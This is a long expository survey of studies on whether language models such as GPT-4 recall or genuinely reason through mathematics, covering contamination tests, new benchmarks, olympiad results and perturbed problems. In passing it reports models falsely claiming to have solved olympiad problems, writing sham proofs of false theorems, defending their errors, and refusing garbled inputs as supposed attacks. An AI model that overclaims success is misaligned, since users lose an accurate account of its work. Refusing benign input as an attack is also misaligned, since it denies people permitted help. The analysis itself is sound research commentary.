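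The study's design can't support its general conclusion either. The five cases came from a larger pool of easy problems that GPT-4 had failed, and Yousefzadeh and Cao did not report how many unseen statements it had proved. If it had proved 90 out of 100, they could still have published five failures. They also had no comparison set of equally easy statements with proofs online, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 failed because the proofs weren't available.

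A mathematician who had never used Lean would also have failed all five, so the obvious check was to ask GPT-4 for the same proofs in English. The two researchers' later study of the 2022 olympiad problem is the stronger evidence, because they asked for proofs in ordinary language and GPT-4 still failed.

### Why some answers improved

Yousefzadeh and Cao asked GPT-4 some other questions twice, in June and October 2023. One was to prove that (2*ᵗ* − 3*t*)*t*/4*ᵗ* is at most 1/12 for every real number *t*. In June, GPT-4 suggested calculus and warned that the proof might take "a great deal of effort", but did not attempt one. In October it gave a partial proof. The problem doesn't need calculus. If *u* = *t*/2*ᵗ*, the expression becomes *u* − 3*u*². Subtracting this from 1/12 gives 3(*u* − 1/6)², which is never negative.

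Another problem was to prove that (*x* − *y*)² is positive when *x* and *y* are different. In June, GPT-4 relied on the fact that powers of positive numbers are positive, which doesn't cover cases where *x* − *y* is negative, such as *x* = 1 and *y* = 2. In October, it gave a correct proof on the first attempt.

Yousefzadeh and Cao guessed that OpenAI was continually adding to GPT-4's sources, perhaps through extra modules that looked for a matching proof. They suggested that GPT-4 might be repeating a proof that someone elsewhere had supplied. They thought such additions were hard to reconcile with GPT-4's statement that it was a fixed model.

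A new release is a simpler explanation. OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-4 during 2023, so the version answering users could change even if each version stayed fixed. GPT-4's replies in June dated its last update to September 2021, while its replies in October gave January 2022 as the end of its training data. Such replies are often wrong, so they don't prove that the version changed, but we would expect a newer version to give a later date. Luck may also have played a part, because a language model chooses its tokens partly at random and can answer the same question well one day and badly the next.

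None of this rules out copying. A new version might have been trained on the missing proof, or it might simply have become better at Lean. Four months and a few questions are not enough to tell which happened.

### A thousand new school problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took a more reliable approach and had people write new questions. Their employer, Scale AI, paid annotators to write them in the style of GSM-8K, the school mathematics benchmark on which OpenAI had reported 92% for GPT-4. The annotators saw three GSM-8K problems at a time and were not allowed to use a language model. In one new problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 by selling them, so he needs to sell them at $44 each.

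A second group of annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After further checks, 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems remained. The researchers called this set GSM1k and kept it off the internet.

A lower score on the new set would be weak evidence that the model had seen the old answers if the new problems were harder. To compare the difficulty, Zhang and colleagues gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as possible. Participants solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. When other annotators had to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

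| Model | Old problems (GSM-8K) | New problems (GSM1k) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |

GPT-4 did slightly better on the new problems than on the old ones, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Some smaller models did clearly worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the more likely a model was to generate the text of the old problems, the more its score tended to drop on the new ones, which suggests that some models had partly memorised the benchmark. But even Phi-2, whose score fell by six percentage points, solved half of the new problems.

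This is strong evidence that GPT-4 did not get its school arithmetic right by recalling the answers. It also shows that outsiders could test for copying without access to the training data, which Gary Marcus had doubted. But the researchers ran the test between April and July 2024, on a later version of GPT-4 than the one Bubeck's team had used, and each prompt included five worked examples from GSM-8K. The problems needed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so the test did not measure whether GPT-4 could prove things.

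### New olympiad problems

Olympiads provide new proof problems every year. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used the six problems from the US olympiad of March 2025, each worth seven points. They began testing within hours of the problems' release. They tested 11 reasoning models, giving each model four attempts at every problem, but did not include GPT-4, which was by then two years old. Four judges with experience at or near the level of a national olympiad team marked the solutions, with two judges for each.

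Most of the models scored 2 points or less out of 42. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. Petrov and colleagues say it was available before the contest, but a later paper from the same group, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), puts the best model available before the contest at just under 5%, or about 2 points. The later paper seems to be right, since Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro a few days after the contest.

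A late-May update of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 got the highest score, 12.6, when solutions had been online for two months. The original version had scored 2.0. The update earned full marks on Problem 1 in all four attempts, and we can't tell whether it had trained on a solution or had become better at proofs. But it scored zero on Problems 2, 3 and 5, so having solutions online did not guarantee that the model could solve a problem.

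These low scores don't show that the models had copied their answers elsewhere. The same kinds of model did about as well as top human competitors in contests that ask only for a number. Problem 5 illustrates the difference. It asks for which positive whole numbers *k* the sum

C(*n*, 0)*ᵏ* + C(*n*, 1)*ᵏ* + ⋯ + C(*n*, *n*)*ᵏ*

is divisible by *n* + 1 for every positive whole number *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. When *n* is 2, the sum is 1 + 2*ᵏ* + 1. That is 4 for *k* = 1, 6 for *k* = 2, 10 for *k* = 3 and 18 for *k* = 4, and only 6 and 18 are divisible by 3. This suggests the correct answer, the even numbers, but most of the work is to prove that every even *k* works for every *n*. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem. Petrov and colleagues observed that models often noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that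 it always held. They also almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

Scores then rose very quickly.

| Contest | System | Score | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US olympiad, March 2025 | Best model released beforehand | just under 5% | Four expert judges |
| International olympiad, July 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | 35 / 42 (83%) | Three former medallists |
| US olympiad, March 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 98% | AI graders, with human review |
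| International olympiad, July 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 / 42 (100%) | The olympiad's organisers |

According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), OpenAI's model worked on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the contestants did, without the internet or other tools. It solved five problems, for 35 points, and offered no answer to the sixth, unlike the models that had presented wrong solutions as correct in March. Only 26 of the 630 contestants did better. Google DeepMind's system also scored 35.

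The March 2026 result is a less reliable test of whether the model can solve new problems. OpenAI published its documentation for GPT-5.5 in April, after the contest, so the training data could have included solutions. An earlier version, GPT-5.4, scored 95%.

In July 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the first perfect score by an AI model at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) says companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions by a deadline. RedNote said the rules banned human help during the test. Seven of the 666 contestants also had perfect scores.

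Huawei also scored 42, but we learn less about language models from its result. According to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), the company entered a system designed for contests that could use tools for symbolic calculation and geometrical drawing.

Copying finished solutions can't explain the results of the systems that took part in the international olympiads. But those results don't rule out copying by GPT-4, which was trained differently and did far worse on proofs.

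Success on new problems does not rule out imitation. *Beyond Benchmarks* took statements from recent research papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it noticed the error or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. A false statement has no correct proof to copy, so a model that failed had written something that only looked like a proof. The request to "prove" the statement may have encouraged models to play along, and errors in research mathematics can be hard to spot. Still, someone who understood the subject would probably notice more often that the argument did not work.

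### How new a problem has to be

A problem that is new to a model may still be solvable by a method in its training data. For example, the proof that no natural number squared is 27 depends on 27 lying between 5² and 6², and the same proof works for 40 with 6² and 7². A Google search may find no formal proof for 27, but anyone who has seen the method only has to change the numbers. If GPT-4 had succeeded, a critic could have said that it had copied the method.

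That objection applies strongly to the school problems, which Scale AI's annotators deliberately modelled on old ones. It is weaker for olympiad problems. Contestants do learn standard techniques, and the inequality *x*² + *y*² ≥ 2*xy* in the "Sparks of AGI" problem is among the most familiar, but they have to think of asking whether a number is its own partner without any hint from the problem. The objection is weaker still for open research problems, which have no known solution to copy.

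These studies checked whether an answer already existed, not how much its method resembled earlier ones. A critic can therefore accept GPT-4's score on the new school problems and still say that it imitated known methods. That is a demanding standard, because a contestant who solves an olympiad problem with a technique from a book gets full marks. The standard is easier to defend for a system that may have been trained on nearly every such book, but then we have to decide whether knowing when a method applies is part of understanding or only a better kind of copying. One way to test for that knowledge is to change a familiar problem so that the usual method no longer works.

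## Whether the ability survives small changes to a problem

Several critics held that anyone who understands a method can still use it when the names, the numbers or one of the rules change, and they applied this criterion to language models. A pupil who understands percentages, for example, can take 10% off the price of a coat and can also take 15% off the price of a bicycle.

Researchers call a system robust if its accuracy stays the same when the names and numbers in a problem change, as it should. They call a familiar task with one rule changed a counterfactual task. The changed rule makes the old answers wrong, so the solver has to adapt the method.

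Yousefzadeh and Cao relied on this criterion when they cited an experiment with counterfactual tasks as a sign that GPT-4 was good at reciting and bad at reasoning. Researchers at Apple later used the same criterion to argue that the models of 2024 could not reason logically at all. The people who ran the first experiments on GPT-4 were usually more careful than those who cited their work.

### A temperature formula and a cipher

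In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) suggested viewing GPT-4 as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". Based on how it had learned, they predicted that it would do better on tasks that are common on the internet than on rare ones of equal difficulty.

One common task is converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. McCoy and colleagues compared it with multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which has no particular use. For the number 328, the two calculations are

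328 × 9/5 + 32 = 590.4 + 32 = 622.4
328 × 7/5 + 31 = 459.2 + 31 = 490.2

GPT-4 answered the first problem correctly but incorrectly gave 457.6 for the second. Over the whole test, it scored 33% with the temperature formula and 0% with the other formula. Lead melts at about 328 °C, so GPT-4's training data may even have included this pair of temperatures.

In a follow-up, McCoy and colleagues used only numbers that people rarely convert, those above 500 that were not multiples of 10. Someone who can multiply and add would not need hints in the prompt, but two hints improved GPT-4's results. One was a mention of Celsius and Fahrenheit, where the original prompt gave only the formula. The other was an opening statement that GPT-4 had to return an answer based on an input, which added no information.

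The prompts asked for a single number, so GPT-4 could not write down 459.2 before adding 31. Few people could do that calculation instantly in their heads. The score of 0% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 didn't know how to multiply and add, but the gap between its scores on the two formulas suggests that much of its success with temperatures came from familiarity.

| Task | Common version | Changed version |
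|---|---|---|
| Apply a formula | 33% (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (multiply by 7/5, add 31) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse alphabetical order) |
| Sort numbers | 82% (ascending) | 80% (descending) |
| Multiply three-digit numbers | 46% (written in digits) | 17% (written in words with alternating capitals) |

In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order came up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while descending order came up only about 1.5 times as often as ascending. As McCoy and colleagues had predicted, GPT-4's sorting accuracy differed greatly between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but hardly at all between ascending and descending order.

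Their most striking result came from a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 2, for example, "cat" becomes "ecv". GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. People often use shifts of 1 and 3 to explain the cipher, and Julius Caesar used 3. Counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three, so GPT-4 was not decoding the sentences by counting back the number of letters it had been given.

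GPT-4 was more accurate when the prompt asked it to write out its steps, but it still did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 2. McCoy, who later debated Bubeck in public, wrote with his colleagues that some tasks were harder for these models than others, but that they were not claiming to have found "fundamental incapabilities".

### Addition in base 9

In base 9, the 4 in 47 stands for four nines rather than four tens, and there is no digit 9. To add 47 and 35 in base 9, we start with 7 + 5, which is 12, or one nine with 3 left over. We write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 83, compared with 82 in base 10. This is the method children learn at school, except that we carry at nine instead of ten.

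*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on a thousand two-digit addition problems in each of five bases. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while bases 9 and 11 are rare.

| Base | Answer only | With written steps | With written steps, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
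| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 might have failed in base 9 because it missed the instruction and added in base 10. Wu and colleagues checked this by asking it which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly, so it had usually registered the change of base but often could not apply it when adding.

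The gap widened with longer sums. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps for adding four-digit numbers, it scored 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues attributed the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, too many for GPT-4 to have memorised every sum. It seems more likely that it had learned a general routine for base 10 that did not transfer well to other bases.

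Wu and colleagues also tested drawing, the ability that had impressed Bubeck. They asked GPT-4 to write code that drew various objects, then to draw the same objects upside down without commands that rotate a finished image. Human judges accepted 86% of the normal drawings and 51% of the upside-down ones. The unicorn was among the objects that GPT-4 struggled to draw upside down. Although GPT-4 had earlier put a horn back on a unicorn that faced the other way, this ability too seems not to have been fully general.

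### Long multiplication

Multiplying larger numbers follows the same rules but takes more steps. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and that its accuracy fell close to zero as the numbers grew.

They argued that models learn shortcuts for parts of the answer. One of McCoy's test items shows how this could work:

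285 × 796 = 285 × 700 + 285 × 90 + 285 × 6
= 199,500 + 25,650 + 1,710
= 226,860

GPT-4 gave the right answer when the numbers were written in digits. When McCoy's team wrote them as words in capital letters, it answered 226,620, and with alternating capitals it answered 226,960. Both wrong answers start with 226 and end in 0, and the mistakes are in the middle. The last digit depends only on 5 × 6, which ends in 0, and rounding to 300 × 800 = 240,000 gives the first digit and the length of the answer. The middle digits need the whole calculation.

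Dziri and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. If a system gets each step right with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others, it gets all *n* steps right with probability (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. A system that makes a mistake in 2% of steps will complete 26 steps correctly about 59% of the time, but 100 steps only about 13%. The same formula applies to a person who knows long multiplication but occasionally slips, so falling accuracy on longer problems does not by itself show that a system lacks the method.

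Another experiment by Dziri and colleagues is harder to explain by slips. They trained GPT-3, the older model, on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes as those in its training set but failed on larger ones. A system that almost never slips on one size should be only a little less accurate on the next size up. The retrained model had apparently learned something that worked only for the sizes it was trained on. Dziri and colleagues didn't have the access needed to train GPT-4 in the same way, so the result is only indirect evidence about that model.

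### From a drop in accuracy to a lack of understanding

The argument that critics built on these experiments has three steps:

1. Anyone who understands a method can use it after a small change to the problem.
2. GPT-4's accuracy fell after small changes.
3. So GPT-4 did not understand the method.

The conclusion follows only if "can use it" means "can use it equally well", and people don't meet that standard. Most adults would be slow and careless in base 9, although they understand addition. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which bilingual people did certain problems better in the language they had learned them in than in their other language. They suspect that most of the effects they found in GPT-4 also exist in people, but more weakly. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues gave people the same tests, so nobody knows how large the difference between people and GPT-4 is.

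Wu and colleagues reply that people would manage if they had enough time. That is plausible for base 9, but GPT-4 also improved with more help. Sixteen worked examples raised its score from 38.6% to 88.4%. OpenAI had already finished training the network and the examples did not alter it, so it must have been able to learn the changed rule from a page of text.

Even before it was shown examples, GPT-4 was doing something right, since it got about a quarter of the sums correct without written steps. Guessing would almost never produce a correct two-digit sum. Ignoring the base would not have helped much either, judging by an early version of Anthropic's Claude, which scored 99.8% in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9.

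It may have been a crude trick. In the example above, the ordinary answer is 82 and the base-9 answer is 83. Adding 1 to the ordinary answer always works when only the units column carries, which happens in roughly 15% of random two-digit sums. A system could do that without understanding place value. But the trick can't produce 88% accuracy, because most of the sums also carry in the tens column. A system that reliably handles carries in both columns has learned most of what it takes to add two-digit numbers in base 9.

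GPT-4 sometimes lost almost all of an ability when the problem changed slightly. Wu and colleagues asked it whether short chess openings were legal, then swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops. Its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would score 50%, although it could say where the pieces now stood. GPT-4 therefore met the same criterion for some abilities but not others, which fits the view that understanding comes in degrees and that GPT-4 had different amounts of it for different subjects. Wu and colleagues came close to this view when they wrote that reasoning and reciting are not a dichotomy and can coexist on a continuum, a point that Yousefzadeh and Cao leave out of their summary of the results.

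Passing such tests doesn't prove understanding either, since a pocket calculator multiplies rare numbers as reliably as common ones. The tests measure how general a method is, and they showed that GPT-4's methods were often less general than its scores on familiar tasks suggested.

### School problems with new numbers

By 2024 the argument had moved to newer models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, turned 100 problems from the school benchmark GSM-8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They then filled in each template 50 times. Each version required the same reasoning as the original problem, unlike the newly written tests that Scale AI had commissioned.

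They also made some problems harder by adding conditions. In the original version of one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $6 + $25 = $31. The harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill above $10. The call then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount.

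Each problem in a last set included a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
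|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to copy reasoning steps from their training data. For the stronger models, the results from changing names and numbers in the problems give little support for this conclusion. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by a tenth of a percentage point.

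Some of the other drops may be due to chance. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov use basic statistics to question the analysis. The score on the original problems is uncertain because it comes from only 100 questions. A model that would solve 93% of such problems in the long run can easily solve 96 of a particular 100. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under these critics' assumptions, which they do not share.

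Adding conditions doesn't test robustness, because it makes the problems longer. Adding irrelevant clauses does test it, and the drops in accuracy are far too large to be chance. School problems rarely mention a fact for no reason, which might excuse the kiwi mistake but not the one o1-preview made in a problem about Liam, who buys school supplies. At the prices the problem gives as current, they come to $291. The problem adds that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. It applied a familiar operation to a number because the number was there, much as the system in Davis's older example multiplied whenever a problem contained the word "every".

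Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect such variation from a grade-school student who understood the mathematics, but they did not test any students. The model o1-preview solved 77% of the problems despite the irrelevant clause, which would be hard to explain if it had no grasp of which facts mattered.

### Reasoning models and longer puzzles

McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) that reasoning models closed much of the gap between common and rare tasks. They gave o1-preview five pairs of tasks from their earlier work, including the temperature formula and a similar formula with no common use, and it did about equally well on the common and rare task in each pair.

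The gap reopened on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1-preview was again better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% when the hidden sentence was an improbable string of words to 92% when it was a likely one. Even where it was equally accurate on the common and rare versions of a task, the model sometimes wrote much longer working for the rare one. A person who knows a method well but has practised it mostly one way might show the same pattern, so these results fit incomplete mastery better than a total lack of understanding.

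In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the size of a problem. Several of them had worked on the Apple study of school problems. They used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg for storage. The solver moves one disc at a time and can't put a larger disc on a smaller one.

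The puzzle has a simple solution. To move three discs, a solver moves the top two to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the other two on top of it. Moving two discs takes three moves, so moving three takes 3 + 1 + 3 = 7. In general, *n* discs take 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15.

The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to near zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they were well below their limit of about 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

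*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published the same month, attributes the failures to the design of the test. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, according to one of its authors. If each move takes about ten tokens, a full solution for 15 discs needs over 300,000 tokens, several times the limit. The comment also objects that the researchers had not checked whether every puzzle had a solution. In one puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues gave the larger groups a boat that holds three, which makes the puzzle impossible for six or more pairs.

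Marking a model wrong on an impossible puzzle is an error, and those results are worthless as evidence about reasoning. The output limit explains the failures on the largest towers, but it is less clear that it explains failures on towers whose solutions fit within it. The comment suggests that the models stopped early because they had some awareness of how much they could write. Occasional slips could also explain these failures. A solver that gets 99.9% of moves right will complete all 1,023 moves for 10 discs only about 36% of the time.

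Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models did no better when the method was spelled out for them. They counted this as a further weakness, and it is one, but it suggests that the models had more difficulty carrying out the steps than finding them. The comment proposes accepting other forms of solution, such as a short program that prints the moves. That would be a fairer test of understanding the method, because a mathematician can show that they understand the Tower of Hanoi without writing out 32,767 moves.

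### Tests on the models of 2026

The strongest models now cope with most of these changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to mathematical problems and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its performance on average, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. All the models tested did fairly well when the benchmark replaced words in a problem.

Models with downloadable weights did much worse when the transformation garbled the text or encoded it visually, and some fell to 0% on certain changes. This weakness may be in reading rather than mathematics, since a mathematician could also fail to solve a problem because the letters were scrambled. In some cases, a model refused to answer because it classified the odd-looking text as an attack.

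*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared written reasoning on school problems with a method in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it. The program does the arithmetic perfectly, yet this method was the least robust to new names and numbers. If the model misreads the problem, the computer runs the wrong calculation, whereas a model reasoning in words may still notice the error. The arithmetic that GPT-4 struggled with is no longer the main obstacle in school problems.

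In August 2026 another group reused the 100 problems behind the Apple study in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. They applied seven kinds of change and gradually increased the strength of each, because earlier studies had tried only one strength. The stronger models mostly handled changes to the format and wording. They failed most sharply on questions with impossible premises, where the right response is to say there is no answer.

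A question of this kind might say that a baker has 12 rolls, sells 15, and wants to know how many are left. Subtraction gives −3, and a solver who only recognises the type of problem may answer −3 or 3. Models made a similar mistake when they tried to prove the false theorems in *Beyond Benchmarks*, and pupils make it too. But a solver who understands subtraction has a reason to reject the question, because a baker with 12 rolls cannot sell 15. Current models reject such questions less reliably than their scores on the ordinary versions would suggest.

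## Whether what the model says matches how it calculates

Tests with altered problems measure whether a model's answers are right, but some critics want more. They may expect a model's explanations to agree with what it does, so that a model that defines prime numbers correctly does not then call 15 prime. Or they may expect the model to reach its answer by the right kind of process, such as working out a sum instead of looking it up.

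Both criteria affect Bubeck's case, because he counted GPT-4's ability to explain its answers as one sign of its intelligence. If a model can produce an explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer, the explanation is weaker evidence of intelligence.

### Written steps and a one-digit change

Bubeck's team reported some of GPT-4's clearest failures. According to a reader who quoted "Sparks of AGI" at length, the team asked the model to evaluate expressions such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157. Few people could work out the answer, 41,170, in their heads. GPT-4 did better when the team told it to write down the intermediate steps first, getting every answer right for numbers from 1 to 40 and 90% right for numbers from 1 to 200.

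GPT-4's method worked when it wrote out the steps but not reliably when it didn't, and most people are also less reliable when they calculate in their heads. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that the model very often skipped a step even in its written working, as though the step were unnecessary.

His favourite example of a failure needs planning as well as arithmetic. It starts from 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which is 588. The task is to change one digit so that the result changes in a particular way. Suppose the new result has to be 615, which is 27 more. The obvious approach is to check what each digit does:

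| Digit | Adding 1 to it raises the result by | Can it add exactly 27? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | No |
| 7 (in 3 × 7) | 3 | No, the 7 would have to become 16 |
| 2 (in 21) | 270 | No |
| 1 (in 21) | 27 | Yes, because 21 + 22 × 27 = 615 |
| 2 (in 27) | 210 | No |
| 7 (in 27) | 21 | No |

Bubeck said GPT-4 would instead simply write that changing, say, the third digit would work, then try it and fail. Here the third digit is the 2 in 21. Changing it to a 3 gives 858, and no other choice for that digit comes close to 615.

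The order of the words makes the task hard. A reply that begins "Change the 1 in 21" gives the solution in its opening words, so the network has to compare the six digits before it prints those words. It can do only a fixed amount of calculation for each token. If that is not enough, it prints a guess and then has to continue from it. GPT-4 may have defended its mistakes instead of withdrawing them because, in most writing, what follows a claim supports it.

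Bubeck also described a partial remedy, which was to have a second session of GPT-4 check the first one's work. The second session would immediately spot a detail that the first had invented in a summary. GPT-4 could therefore detect some errors that it would not acknowledge in its own text.

He thought that next-word prediction might be enough for training, but that a system would need something more when it wrote, so that it could plan and go back over its mistakes. Reasoning models still produce one token at a time, but their training rewards written steps that lead to a correct answer, so they learn to try possibilities and abandon bad ones before answering. They can write out a table like the one above, and then they only have to pick the row marked yes.

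Producing one token at a time doesn't rule out planning either. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed that word, it wrote one ending in "habit". They found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

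GPT-4 may have planned the rhymes in its proof about primes in a similar way, though nobody has checked. Thinking of a rhyme is also easier than comparing six digits. Bubeck was right that GPT-4 failed at this kind of planning, but its word-by-word output can't fully explain why.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

People who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually recognise it and write a few lines that follow it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then produced words that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that they did not. The paper names this pattern after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

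They start by asking why exams work for people. An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a subject, but people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Suppose pupils make only two mistakes about prime numbers. Some think that every odd number above 1 is prime, and others think that 1 is prime. Asking about 9 and 1 is then enough, because the first mistake gives the wrong answer for 9 and the second for 1. A pupil who says neither number is prime must have the right idea.

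Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. In symbols, let *f*(*x*) be 1 if someone accepts *x* as an example of a concept and 0 if they reject it, and let *f*₀ be the correct function. *H* is the set of functions that people actually have in their heads. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is as small as possible and

*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*₀, for every *f* in *H*.

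A language model's function may lie outside *H*. For example, the model could correctly say that 9 and 1 are not prime but then call 15 prime, which fits neither of the pupils' mistakes. This makes Bubeck's complaint about tests designed for people more precise.

For the experiment, the researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. This is how often they failed:

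| Task | All seven models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 27% | 24% |
| Make up an example | 40% | 38% | 39% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% | 35% | 52% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first task. (The published rates for that task are twice as high, because the researchers scaled them so that guessing would score 1.)

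In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a blogger on the forum LessWrong objects that students memorise definitions all the time without being able to use them. If so, a correct definition is not a keystone for people, and the comparison between people and models collapses. Mancoridis and colleagues gave no people the same tasks. They point to examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but examples can't supply a rate. The blogger doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. (The post also understates two of the rates. It halves all three to undo the scaling, although the researchers had scaled only the first.)

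Most of the concepts were not mathematical, and GPT-4 was not among the models. The concepts closest to mathematics came from game theory, where one task was to construct a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy, meaning one that does better than that player's other options whatever the opponents do.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models contradicted themselves. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. GPT-4o's two responses conflicted about 32% of the time, while those of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini conflicted less than 2% of the time. But in another test, where models wrote related questions, answered them and graded their own answers, o3-mini's grading contradicted its answers about 33% of the time, more often than GPT-4o's did.

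In one published case from this second test, Claude made up a question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father's grandfather and the other person's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude answered that the two people were third cousins, which is right, because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both. When Claude had to grade this answer, it marked it wrong. The contradiction could come from a slip in counting generations as easily as from a confused idea of what a cousin is, and the test counts both in the same way.

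Beger and colleagues built on this work in 2026 with tests on grid puzzles. Some models wrote a correct program for a puzzle's rule but got other questions about the same puzzle wrong. Their wrong answers agreed with their programs only 21% of the time, and Beger and colleagues conclude that models frequently contradict a rule they have stated correctly. The 21% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. It would be more useful to know how often a model with a correct program fails to apply the rule. The models also answered each question in a new session, so they could not consult the programs they had written.

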